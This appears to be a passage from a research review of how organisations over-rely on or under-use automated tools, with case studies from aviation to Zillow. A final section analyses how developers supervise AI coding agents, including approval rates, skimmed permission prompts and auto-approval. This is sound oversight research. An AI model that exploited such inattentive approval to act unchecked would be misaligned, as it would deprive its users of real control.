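The policy was only one of several things that went wrong. According to The Christian Science Monitor, the board also blamed the complexity of the 777's autothrottle, which adjusts engine power, and Boeing training materials that did not make clear when the autothrottle would not maintain speed. The instructor pilot, who had not supervised a trainee during his own preparation for the role, did not intervene in time. A pilot with more practice at manual flying might have noticed the falling speed sooner, but a clearer autothrottle or a quicker instructor might also have prevented the crash.

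The NTSB wanted Asiana to give pilots more opportunities to fly manually, but also to reinforce adherence to its standard operating procedures, so its recommendations went beyond looser rules. The second recommendation fits Bhana's survey, in which pilots associated good written procedures with less complacency. An investigator told the Flight Safety Foundation that Asiana later added straight-in visual approaches to its training. The FAA also introduced new training requirements on manual flight.

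### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles and fires interceptors at them. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British aircraft and an American F/A-18, killing three crew members. The system had classified one aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar and the other as a ballistic missile.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Department of Defense, found that Patriot missile batteries operated under a largely automatic protocol and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. Heavy missile attacks would require such a protocol, but in Iraq the batteries engaged nine enemy missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights.

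As with an alarm for a rare infection, even a very accurate classifier would produce a high proportion of false alarms because real missiles were rare. The board estimated that Patriots might have observed friendly aircraft on millions of occasions. If there were five million, and the system mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile once in a million, it would raise five false alarms alongside nine real ones. Patriot crews had little chance to learn to distrust the alarms, because the false ones would have been spread over some 60 batteries and the crews had been trained to trust the system.

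The U.S. Army Research Laboratory puts the friendly-fire rate at 18 percent of engagements (two out of eleven), but the two shootdowns amount to about 0.005 percent of coalition flights. The first figure is the better measure of whether a crew should have trusted the system's identification of a target, and the second is closer to the risk a pilot faced on one flight.

The Patriot missile system could have been operated with more human control. John Hawley, a psychologist who first worked on the Patriot in the late 1970s, writes in an account for the think tank CNAS (2017) that it has an automatic and a semi-automatic mode. According to MIT Technology Review, the 40 American batteries in Iraq were set to a high degree of automation. That setting was therefore someone's choice rather than a technical necessity.

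A different mode alone might not have prevented the deaths. The radio equipment that identifies friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Links between batteries and other air-defence systems were weak, so a crew could be "very much alone", in the board's words. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had atrophied.

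An operator asked to approve each launch would therefore have had little basis for disagreeing with the computer, unlike the Allegheny County hotline staff, who could check a score against other information. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, but said this would also require changes to software, displays and training.

The board also judged the Patriot a substantial success against its intended targets. The batteries destroyed at least eight of the nine missiles and probably the ninth, and none caused damage or loss of life. Slower, more manual operation might have prevented the shootdowns of the aircraft, but it might also have let a missile through. Two shootdowns and nine missile engagements are too few to show which rule would have led to fewer deaths.

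### Nominal checks in Poland and the UK

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. According to GISWatch, a clerk interviewed each person at a computer, and the program gave each piece of information between 0 and 8 points and used the total to assign a group. The clerk had limited room to record anything unusual. For example, the question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 predetermined answers, according to HIIG, a German research institute. The algorithm put 2 percent of people in the first group, 65 percent in the second and 33 percent in the third.

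According to the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, single mothers, people with disabilities and rural residents were more likely to be placed in the third group, which had less chance of receiving assistance. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that profiling deprived people of the right to appeal and excluded many of them from employment programmes.

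A clerk was present in every case, but mostly to ask questions and enter answers, so clerks may seldom change a result even when they do not trust the tool. Many Polish job centres did not trust it. In the government's own evaluation, 44 percent said that profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80 percent wanted the system changed. A rigid rule can therefore make an office rely fully on a tool that its staff think worthless. Their distrust would ordinarily lead to under-use, but the rule prevents it from affecting decisions, and managers who looked only at the profiles would never learn of it.

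The staff had good reason for their doubts. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, found that the data about unemployed people were unreliable, and that the designers had misapplied a psychometric model and fitted the formula to their prior assumptions. Giving clerks more discretion might have protected some people from a bad profile, but it would not have fixed the formula. The country's Human Rights Commissioner referred the system to the Constitutional Court on the narrower ground that parliament should have specified in law which data the system could use. The government later scrapped it.

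The UK's interior ministry, the Home Office, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend what officials should do next in immigration cases. In August 2025 the campaign group Privacy International complained about it to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data-protection law. The documents accompanying *ICO complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (2025) include staff manuals and a training guide.

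Privacy International reports, based on disclosed material, that officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejected recommendation than an accepted one. Suppose an official handles 60 recommendations a day and each explanation takes five minutes to write. Rejecting 12 of them would take an hour longer than accepting them all, and an official with a backlog might well decide that a doubtful recommendation was good enough.

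By contrast, the Home Office says in statements quoted by the ICO that IPIC only gives recommendations and is "not an automated decision-making tool". It says a member of staff considers each recommendation and can accept or reject it, with no targets for either. It adds that the tool follows business rules and is not trained.

Both descriptions can be true. Having no targets removes one source of pressure, but the form is still just as long. However, Allegheny's hotline staff resisted wrong scores despite a similar obstacle. Written reasons for rejections could also help the ministry see where the tool goes wrong.

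A campaign group's reading of the manuals can't show whether officials over-rely on IPIC. The Home Office could find out by having independent caseworkers decide a random sample of cases without seeing the recommendation. It could also require officials to briefly explain a random sample of their acceptances. This would reduce the difference in effort between accepting and rejecting a recommendation, and would show whether officials had a reason for agreeing.

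### How far technical framing explains these cases

Robodebt only partly fits technical framing. The department wanted savings and saw staff as a cost to remove, and according to the Royal Commission, it consulted no outside groups with an interest in welfare. But technical framing normally involves examining the tool's performance carefully, which the department didn't do. The Commission found that it launched the full online system without properly evaluating its pilots or testing the screens on users.

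But some of the people responsible knew that the scheme also carried a legal risk. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. The cabinet submission left averaging out and falsely claimed that the new approach would not change how income was assessed. Ministers who read it would have thought the department was proposing a more efficient way to do what it already did. The technical framing therefore partly served to hide a legal problem, and a better study of compliance officers' work would not have prevented that.

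Polish researchers make a related point about job centres. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* calls the profiling program a "supposedly neutral and purely technical" tool and examines the values and norms built into it. Its designers had to decide what made someone employable and who deserved what help. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, trace how people made such decisions behind the scenes while developing the algorithm. A scoring formula can turn a political choice into a technical detail that clerks and claimants have no chance to dispute.

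Open Minds' *Audit Of Michigan Integrated Data Automated System* (2017) summarises Michigan's stated goals for MiDAS as better customer service, more accurate data, and improved security and privacy. These are goals for replacing a computer system, and none concerns how an official decides whether someone who filled in a form wrongly meant to cheat. That is suggestive, but the goals don't show how the agency decided to let the system issue findings unchecked.

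The other cases fit less well. The Patriot's automatic protocol was based on a serious analysis of one job, defence against mass missile attack, and failed when crews had to do another. Asiana may have adopted its policy for safety, since automation has made flying safer, as Hart himself said. Careful people can write a rule that later does harm, either because conditions change or because the skills it displaces fade too slowly for anyone to notice. Such organisations would benefit more from reviewing the rule regularly than from studying it better before introducing it.

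### Why inquiries can't measure how often rules fail

Governments hold inquiries after disasters, so inquiries cover hardly any rules that worked. Suppose 200 agencies let software issue decisions unchecked, and five of them have a scandal. Another 50 require an official to approve each decision, and five of those also have a scandal. The failure rate is 2.5 percent for the unchecked systems and 10 percent for the checked ones. But someone who read all ten inquiries would find five cases under each rule and might think the rules equally dangerous, because nobody investigated the other 240 agencies.

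The same problem affects Asiana's policy. The airline's other pilots presumably landed many planes safely under it, and having the autopilot on may have made some of those flights safer. Investigators also tend to notice a policy after a crash, while the same policy at an airline with a good record attracts no attention.

The inquiries did not conclude that automation was the problem. CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal* quotes the Royal Commission as accepting that automated systems can make official decisions more consistent, accurate and transparent when governments use them well. The Commission recommended a body to monitor such systems, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, and did not call for a return to fully manual processing.

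Inquiries are also more likely to examine over-reliance than under-use, because its harms are easier to see. An agency that acts on a machine's mistake may send someone a letter demanding money, or wreck an aircraft. When staff ignore a good recommendation, the harm is usually that someone doesn't receive a benefit or that nobody inspects a dirty kitchen, and the people affected may never know that the tool was right. The four well-documented cases of over-reliance are therefore no evidence that it is more common than under-use.

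## AI tools that staff ignored or organisations dropped

Most of what we know about AI tools that staff ignored comes from researchers who watched people at work. Dropped tools are easier to find, but organisations often don't say why they dropped them. An organisation may cancel a contract after staff sensibly ignore a poor tool or fail to use a good one, so a case shows under-use only if the tool was worth using.

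### Three radiology departments with the same rule

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, compared three departments in a large US teaching hospital by observing 40 radiologists over ten months. The radiologists used AI tools to look for lung cancer or breast cancer, or to estimate the age of children's bones. All three tools had high published accuracy and gave no reasons for their results. In every department, radiologists formed their own opinion before they clicked to see the tool's result.

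Only the lung radiologists regularly used the tool's results. Radiologists in the other two departments either ignored them or accepted them without much thought. Click records would not have shown this difference, because nearly everyone opened the results.

The lung tool circled each suspected nodule on a CT scan. In most of the cases that Lebovitz and colleagues observed, its results differed from the radiologist's. The radiologist would then zoom in on the spot, scroll through the neighbouring images, change the contrast and look at the patient's older scans. One radiologist checked three circled areas that he had not marked, accepted two and rejected the third. Another recognised two circled areas as normal bone, so he kept his original diagnosis and was more confident in it.

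Lebovitz and colleagues call this "AI interrogation" and consider it the main difference between the departments. The type of image probably mattered, because a CT scan shows the same spot from many angles and gives radiologists more to search than a mammogram or an X-ray. The lung radiologists also knew that they could easily miss a nodule hidden behind a rib, so they had a reason to want a second look. Neither seniority nor general attitudes to AI explained the difference, and junior and senior radiologists used the tools in similar ways.

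Discretion alone therefore didn't prevent under-use. All the radiologists were free to reject the tool's answer, but only some had a practical way to check it. Checking also took time, and the radiologists were already overworked. If the hospital had shortened the time allowed for each scan, the lung radiologists might have started to behave like the others, even under the same autonomy rule.

The study can't show whether the other departments lost anything, because Lebovitz and colleagues examined how people reached a diagnosis and did not check whether it later proved correct. In published research, the lung tool's detection rate was close to that of radiologists. The observations date from 2019, so the systems are now old. They were also fixed versions, because US regulators did not let an approved clinical tool keep learning from new cases.

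Michael Bernstein, who studies how radiologists work with AI, told the managed-care journal AJMC (2026) that emerging evidence suggests radiologists are more accurate overall when they use it. But his own research found that when the AI is wrong, it can lead them into errors they would not have made alone. A department that ignores its AI tool avoids those errors but also loses any overall gain in accuracy.

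The physician Eric Topol and the AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar think radiology is, in Rajpurkar's words, "stuck between distrust and dependence" (*Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, Radiological Society of North America, 2025). They propose that AI and radiologists stop working side by side on the same task. Applied Radiology's *Reimagining AI in Radiology* describes three ways to do this. The AI could gather the patient's history before the radiologist interprets the scan, or the radiologist could interpret it first and have the AI draft the report. AI could also handle routine cases alone and send ambiguous or critical ones to a radiologist.

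A 2026 review, *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*, also links the benefits of combining people and AI to clearly defined roles. This supports firmer rules, provided they differ by type of case. Under the third option, however, nobody would read the routine scans, so the hospital would accept all of the AI's mistakes on them. It would need to know that those mistakes were rare and that the system could distinguish routine scans from difficult ones. The proposal still needs testing in ordinary clinics.

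### A fixed image standard in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness if nobody notices in time. In Thailand, nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist, whose answer could take weeks. Google developed a system that could read the photographs in minutes. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020) examines its use in 11 clinics.

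The system would not assess a photograph below a set standard of quality. This was sensible, because a guess based on a blurred image could miss the disease. But good photographs need a dark room, and few of the clinics had one they could use for screening. The system rejected about a fifth of the 1,838 images nurses submitted in the first months.

Under the study's rules, a patient whose image the system rejected had to see an eye specialist elsewhere. Someone with healthy eyes could face a long journey and lose a day's pay. Nurses were frustrated when the system rejected an image in which they could see no sign of disease. They could take another image, but they had no authority to accept the rejected one, and a second attempt held up a full waiting room. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part in the study.

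This case is one of the clearest links between a rigid rule and under-use. The standard did not allow for the clinic's lighting or the burden a referral placed on the patient. The nurses knew about both but could not adjust the standard, so they kept some patients away from the tool.

Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) later tested the system in Thai primary care and found it about as accurate as retina specialists. The harm came mostly from automatically referring patients whose images failed the quality standard, so the standard itself could stay as it was. Google's researchers changed the procedure so that a specialist reviewed rejected images alongside the patient's records before anyone had to travel. This took more of the specialists' time, which the system was supposed to save.

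### Two sepsis warnings

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, a medical-records software company, supplied several hundred US hospitals with a model that warned staff when a patient might be developing it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model on about 38,000 stays at a Michigan hospital. At the alert setting examined, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. It flagged 18 percent of all stays, and only about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis.

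Doctors who learned to ignore those warnings would have been reacting sensibly to a weak tool. A rule that made them answer every alert would have reduced measured under-use but taken them away from other patients. Epic objected that hospitals should adjust the model to their own patients before using it. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the company later overhauled the model and recommended that each hospital train it on its own data.

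Duke University Hospital built its own system, Sepsis Watch. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak et al., 2020) describes how the hospital introduced it, and *Repairing Innovation* (Elish and Watkins, 2020) examines the work this took. The system's warnings went to a nurse on the hospital's rapid-response team, not straight to the emergency department doctors. The nurse watched patients' risk scores on a tablet and telephoned the doctor about anyone who seemed in danger. The doctor then decided on treatment.

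The nurses had to work out how to make these calls. They read the patient's chart first, chose a moment when the doctor could listen, and found ways to raise a concern without seeming to tell the doctor what to do. Elish and Watkins call this repair work because it mended the disruption that the new system caused. An organisation that judged the system by its accuracy and licence cost would have overlooked this skilled work, and a manager might have cut the nurse's role as unnecessary.

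Duke had nurses to support its system while Epic's customers got only software, but the nurses may not fully explain Duke's success. Duke also used a different model, which the hospital had developed on its own patients. If seven out of eight warnings had been false, doctors would have tired of the calls and the nurses might have made little difference. Elish and Watkins's evidence covers how staff came to use the system, not how many patients survived because of it.

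### Zillow Offers

Zillow, which runs property websites in the United States, began buying and reselling homes in 2018 through a business called Zillow Offers. It closed the business in November 2021. Former employees say that pricing staff had lost the power to correct the company's offers. If so, over-reliance on an algorithm may have led the company to abandon it.

Most of the detail comes from *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022), filed for shareholders who say that Zillow misled them. It quotes anonymous former employees and press investigations, particularly the Wall Street Journal's *What Went Wrong With Zillow?* (Parker and Putzier, 2021). The complaint presents only the shareholders' allegations, and they wanted to show that the company had hidden something.

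At first, according to the complaint, people had a real part in setting prices. Pricing experts adjusted a starting figure from Zillow's valuation algorithm, the Zestimate. Other models predicted how long a house would take to sell and how its value would change in the meantime. In February 2021 Zillow also began using the Zestimate itself as an opening cash offer in some markets.

House prices then rose faster than Zillow's models predicted. Its offers were too low, so many owners refused them, and the company fell behind its target for purchases. Zillow had aimed to keep its return on each home within 2 percent of break-even before interest, but in the first quarter of 2021 it made about 5.5 percent on the homes it did buy.

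Managers responded with Project Ketchup, a plan to catch up with a larger rival, Opendoor. The company's software began adding money to the prices analysts had approved. Parker and Putzier reported that one addition could be as much as 7 percent and that the system routinely overrode analysts.

The complaint's most specific account comes from a former analyst, who said he could edit other figures in his pricing spreadsheet but not the one labelled "OCS", for Offer Calibration System. He said the system at first added around $10,000 to about one in ten offers, and that by September it was adding money to nine in ten. In one case, it added $75,000 to his $800,000 valuation of a house. Zillow still judged him partly on the accuracy of his valuations. When he and his colleagues complained, the machine-learning team replied that the system was working correctly.

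The evidence that analysts lost the final say over prices is therefore fairly good, since it comes from an employee who used the spreadsheet and from a newspaper that interviewed several others. Zillow has not publicly accepted the shareholders' version. Inman's *Zillow raced to catch up with Opendoor in a secret initiative* (2021), which summarised a Business Insider investigation, says the company declined to comment.

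The courts have not settled the facts. In *Barua v. Zillow Group Inc et al* (2022), a federal judge refused to dismiss most of the claims, and an appeals court ruled in 2025 that the shareholders could sue as a group. According to the appeals ruling, reprinted in Zillow's petition to the Supreme Court (Zillow Group, 2026), the company argued that the use of "manual overlays" became known only on 9 and 17 November 2021, after the period covered by the suit. Those are the dates of the two press investigations, so Zillow may have been arguing only about when investors could have heard the claim, rather than acknowledging that the overlays existed.

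#### Was the algorithm to blame?

The accounts agree that offers rose but differ on where the increases came from, so it is much less clear that an algorithm overruled the analysts.

| Account | What raised the offers or caused the losses | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Former pricing analyst | An "OCS" figure that he could not edit | He believed it was the machine-learning team's forecast of prices 60 to 90 days ahead |
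| Former forecasting employee | Additions averaging 7 to 8 percent in total | The pricing team, as part of a strategy that executives supported |
| Employees interviewed by Business Insider | Offers that were too generous | Overenthusiastic managers |
| Zillow, when it closed the business | Inaccurate forecasts of future prices | The difficulty of predicting the market |

If the analyst is right, Zillow over-relied on a model and had removed the people who could have corrected it. According to the forecasting employee, however, managers overrode both the algorithm and the analysts to buy more homes, and Zillow did not change the algorithm at all to raise its offers. The complaint, as summarised in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (W.D. Wash. 2024), is closer to his version, since it describes purchasing managers who increased the algorithm's price. Both accounts could be partly true, because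 managers might have chosen how aggressively to bid and had a model calculate the amount for each house.

Zillow's finance chief, Allen Parker, also described a deliberate choice. He told analysts that the company had decided it "needed to increase our acquisition pace", even though its pricing model was failing to keep up, according to The Real Deal's *Hubris vs machines vs humans* (2021). On this evidence, Zillow is a doubtful example of over-reliance on AI, but a good example of a rigid rule that caused harm, because its own analysts could not override the price, whoever had chosen it.

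By a rough calculation, the rule could have seemed reasonable at first. Suppose analysts valued a house at $400,000. At the first quarter's rate of return, Zillow would have made about $22,000 on it. Adding 7.5 percent, or $30,000, would turn that gain into an $8,000 loss. That is 2 percent of the price, about the most Zillow had planned to lose. The addition therefore made sense only if analysts' valuations stayed too low and house prices kept rising at the same rate.

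Neither condition was certain to hold. In June, Zillow announced a new version of the Zestimate that responded faster to the market, so the fixed addition may have corrected the same error a second time. House price growth could also slow. The addition stayed in place until somebody senior changed it. Analysts might have limited the damage if they could have removed it for particular houses, as lenders did when they could adjust a credit model's recommendation.

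Besides the complaints, Zillow's purchase figures were a warning sign. One employee told Business Insider that Zillow was buying 74 percent of the homes whose owners asked for an offer, when executives had wanted between 50 and 60 percent. Owners often know their house and street better than a distant buyer, and they are most likely to accept an offer that is too high. Project Ketchup was meant to increase purchases, and they rose from 1,856 homes in the first quarter of 2021 to 9,680 in the third.

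Michigan Public reported that Zillow's home-buying business lost about $304 million in the third quarter. Prices were only part of the problem. To make its offers more attractive, Zillow also deducted less for repairs and paid contractors less, and some of them then refused the work. Unrepaired houses piled up, and each cost $225 a day to hold, according to an employee cited by Inman. More cautious pricing would have reduced the losses but would not have cleared the repair backlog.

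#### Whether Zillow was right to stop

Zillow said it closed the business because it could not predict prices accurately enough to make it safe. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Predictive Models Can Lose the Plot* gives a version of the same explanation, calling it "algorithmic inertia", in which a model designed to follow changing conditions fails to keep pace with them. If that is correct, the tool was not good enough for the job, and dropping the business was reasonable.

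Early in 2021, Zillow's model was known to value homes too low, but the company's losses came from paying too much. The model might have started valuing homes too high as the market changed, though it is at least as likely that managers' additions to its valuations caused much of the overpayment. Fortune (2021) reported a Bank of America study of more than 300 homes that Zillow was trying to sell. In Austin, Zillow had paid prices that implied growth of 27 percent a year since each house last sold, compared with an average of 6 percent a year for the city. This suggests that Zillow overpaid, but the pandemic boom would account for some of the gap, and the figures don't show how much of the overpayment came from the model's errors and how much from the managers' additions.

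Instead of dropping an algorithm, a company can keep it and change who has the final say. The Real Deal describes Orchard, a property start-up whose automated system handled about 70 percent of the process. People handled the rest and stepped in when there were too few similar properties to compare. As with the proposal to give radiologists only the difficult scans, the system has to flag the cases where its output is uncertain. Orchard's business also differed from that of Zillow Offers, so its survival would not prove that its method could have saved Zillow Offers.

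Zillow kept publishing the Zestimate but stopped using the algorithm to commit its own money within days. An estimate that is 5 percent too high does little harm on a website where the owner can ignore it, but the same error on a $400,000 purchase costs $20,000. The tool was therefore good enough to provide information, but perhaps not to be given more autonomy over purchases.

### Customer service at Klarna and the Commonwealth Bank

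In two well-known reversals in customer service, both companies kept their AI but reversed a decision about how many people to employ alongside it.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that an AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer-service chats in its first month, which it said was equivalent to the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that Klarna was recruiting people again so that customers could always speak to a person. He said cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was lower quality.

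That is an unusually direct admission of technical framing by the person responsible. But in November 2025 Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 agents, so the company had expanded its use rather than judging it a poor tool, while hiring people for the conversations it handled badly. All these figures come from Klarna, which was preparing to go public for much of this period and had a reason to appear both efficient and attentive to customers. An "equivalent number of agents" also does not measure how many customers gave up before they got an answer.

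The Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice system for incoming calls. It said the system had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this, saying that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phone. In August the bank reversed the cuts and apologised. It said its original assessment had not adequately considered all relevant business factors and that the jobs were not redundant.

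The bank misjudged how much work would remain. A voice system can answer thousands of simple questions and still leave staff with longer and harder calls, which a count of deflected calls doesn't measure. Bainbridge identified the same problem in chemical plants, where people were left with whatever the machine couldn't do. Nothing in either company's statements suggests that staff ignored the AI or trusted it too much, so the cases are better evidence of how executives can misjudge automation than of how employees respond to it.

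These cases also show why it is hard to learn from company announcements. The union could challenge the bank's figures because its members were answering the calls. Klarna explained its decision in an interview, but it could have started hiring without comment. A company with no union, and a chief executive who didn't discuss the decision publicly, might have made the same correction without anyone outside noticing.

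### Why organisations drop tools

Johnson and colleagues studied 40 algorithms that critics had campaigned against, including chatbots, facial recognition and systems for allocating welfare. Owners had abandoned 24 by the time of the study. In a typical case, someone discovered the system or the harm it did, gathered evidence and publicised it. The owner then responded to the critics and decided whether to repair the system, drop it or carry on.

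Publicity seems to have been important. Two weeks after the Associated Press published a story about algorithms that screen reports of child maltreatment, Oregon's human-services department decided to stop using its own. Owners were also more likely to respond quickly when criticism spread widely online. Getting tools dropped through the courts took years. Lawyers for disabled people in Idaho spent about 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts before they won a settlement over cuts to home care.

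Owners dropped most of the abandoned systems by choice, not because of a court order or new law. Relatively few explained why, and those who did often cited harm. Johnson and colleagues suspect that pressure from shareholders or financial forecasts also influenced some decisions. The explanations about harm may be sincere, but they also make an organisation look responsible, and admitting that staff never used a tool would make the purchase look foolish.

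Some of the cases do involve a rigid rule. Arkansas replaced human assessors with an algorithm that decided how many hours of home care disabled people would receive. Many had their hours cut, and nobody at the state could explain why to one woman, who asked for the old assessments back. The state dropped the algorithm about three years later, after a court had ruled against it. As with Robodebt and Michigan's fraud system, the organisation relied on the output regardless of what its staff thought, and dropped the tool because of outside pressure.

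*Automating Public Services* (Redden and colleagues, 2022), a study from the Data Justice Lab at Cardiff University, examined 61 systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. It gives more support to the idea that many tools were simply poor. In about half the cases, officials' own doubts about whether the system worked contributed to the decision. Criticism from campaigners, press coverage and legal action were also common, and several of these usually occurred together.

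An AI tool can fail to improve results because its output is poor or because staff rarely use it. Suppose a council buys software to predict which families will need help, and social workers consult it in one case out of ten. After a year, the council finds no improvement and cancels the contract. The predictions may have been worthless, or they may have been good but social workers didn't have time to read them. To find out, the council would have to compare the software's past predictions with what happened to the families, including those whose social workers ignored it. If the predictions were good, cancelling was a mistake, and the council should have asked why its staff weren't using them.

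The choice of cases also limits what these studies can show about rules. Johnson and colleagues deliberately selected algorithms that had attracted campaigns and left a public record, so 24 out of 40 is not a general rate of abandonment. A tool that staff quietly ignored until the licence expired would rarely appear in either study. Neither study compared rigid rules with flexible ones. A rigidly imposed system may also be more likely to attract a campaign, because the people it affects can't get an official to make an exception.

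Organisations also sometimes drop AI tools as part of good maintenance. Susan Shelmerdine, a radiologist at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, argues in AuntMinnieEurope's *Is it time for radiology to rethink its approach to AI?* that hospitals should review their tools regularly and replace any that no longer serve their purpose. Under such a policy, a high rate of abandonment might mean that managers were monitoring their tools carefully.

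In most of Johnson and colleagues' cases where an owner withdrew a deployed system, the owner did not reconsider the system's past decisions. For example, companies did not look again at job applications that an algorithm had rejected. The main exceptions followed strong pressure, as when British exam boards replaced grades set by an algorithm with teachers' assessments after students protested.

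## Usage records and surveys of AI assistants and agents at work

Companies that sell AI agents can record which actions their customers approve, reject or interrupt, across millions of ordinary working sessions. The records seldom show whether a decision was right. Researchers can use surveys and interviews to find out why people approved something, but people may misremember how carefully they read it. Most of this evidence comes from programmers. Software engineering made up nearly half of agents' activity on Anthropic's public interface for developers, according to *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, The Decoder's account of a report that Anthropic published in February 2026.

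### Approving each action

Claude Code originally asked users to approve most actions that could do damage. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents the safety features of agents on the market, lists Claude Code's default setting as read-only. The agent could read files freely but needed explicit permission to edit them or run commands. Users could change the setting to let every action go ahead automatically.

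In Anthropic's February data, new users let the agent act without approving each action in about 20 percent of their sessions, while people who had used the product about 750 times did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 percent of turns compared with about 5 percent for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between one message from the user and the next. Anthropic's explanation is that new users have little reason to interrupt because they check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

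If that is right, people who give up approving every action haven't necessarily stopped supervising. But Anthropic acknowledges, in the text reposted as The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that some users may have been adjusting a cautious default to suit themselves. The approval figures also cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have wanted more autonomy from the start, and more cautious people may have used the product less.

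The interruption rate is a poor measure of how many errors people catch. Only 32 percent of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, and another 17 percent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People also correct an agent without interrupting it. *SWE-chat* (2026), an analysis of logs of real coding-agent sessions, found that users more often let Claude Code finish a turn and then told it what to fix than interrupted it. A company that counted only interruptions would therefore underestimate how much its staff supervised the agent.

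That supervision may still not be enough. In the same logs, code changes that people left entirely to the agent introduced security vulnerabilities at roughly 3.8 times the rate of changes people wrote alone. People probably give the agent different kinds of projects from the ones they code themselves, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of supervision.

Anthropic thinks that users give agents less autonomy than the agents could handle, which would be a form of under-use. The agents' longest turns, at the 99.9th percentile, lasted just over 45 minutes in January 2026. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, had estimated that a Claude model of the time could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. But an agent may finish the same tasks much faster than a person. METR's estimate is also for tasks that the model completes half the time, and an engineer may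 have good reason not to hand over work that the model fails so often.

### Why people reject plans more often than actions

Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of requests to take a single action, but Anthropic reported in August 2026 that they reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for approval. A general willingness to agree with the agent can't explain both figures, so what people are asked to approve seems to matter as well as how often they are asked. A plan comes before the work begins, when a change is easy to make, and it usually concerns things the user has an opinion about. A request to run one command may arrive during the work along with dozens of others, and the user may have no view on it.

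Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives some support to this explanation. In about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, people made about 70 percent of decisions about what to do, but only 20 percent of decisions about how to do it. Prompts for single actions therefore tend to be about decisions people otherwise leave to the agent. An AI model identified and classified the decisions from transcripts, so the percentages are approximate.

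However, people might reject plans more often than single decisions without reading them any more carefully, because a plan combines many decisions and a user can object to any of them. Suppose a user would object to 3 percent of decisions, and each plan contains 16 decisions. If the objections are independent, the user approves 97 percent of single decisions but rejects about 39 percent of plans, since 1 − 0.97<sup>16</sup> ≈ 0.39. Rejecting a plan may also be an ordinary way of asking for a second draft.

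The 97 percent approval rate doesn't establish over-reliance either, because most of the approved actions were probably harmless. It also covers only the requests that still reach a person, since many users loosen the prompts or turn them off. The experiment that showed 1,053 testers a dangerous command is much better evidence of over-reliance.

### What developers check

Anthropic's records can't show what users were thinking when they approved an action. Salerno and colleagues asked 107 of the software practitioners in their survey how they handled permission requests. About 48 percent said they read the requests carefully, 34 percent skimmed them, and 21 percent approved them by default.

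Respondents said they were more careful when the risk was higher. Seventy-seven percent paid closer attention to requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64 percent did so when a request was unexpected. Nearly all were more willing to let an agent read files than change them, and 82 percent were more willing to grant permission if the agent worked in an isolated environment. These answers suggest that people try to save their attention for the requests that need it, and a rule requiring approval of every action makes that harder.

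About a third of participants said they had become less careful as they grew more familiar with the tools, and Salerno and colleagues think the true figure is probably higher. One interviewee said that if he had three hours to deliver a piece of work, he would read nothing, let the agent write the code, and ship it if it passed a test afterwards.

The respondents were volunteers from professional contacts and online communities, and they may have overestimated their own diligence. In the full survey, 73 percent believed they fully understood what their agents were doing, but almost half of the 18 interviewees, who had to explain this in their own words, described partial understanding or none.

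Salerno and colleagues warn that developers of permission systems should not treat repeated approvals as evidence of a lasting preference, because someone who clicks "allow" twenty times on a busy afternoon may only want to finish their work.

For an earlier study, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. The developers did much of their supervision before the agent started, by setting limits and working out a plan with it, and then reviewed the result. They rarely watched the agent while it worked, perhaps because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly.

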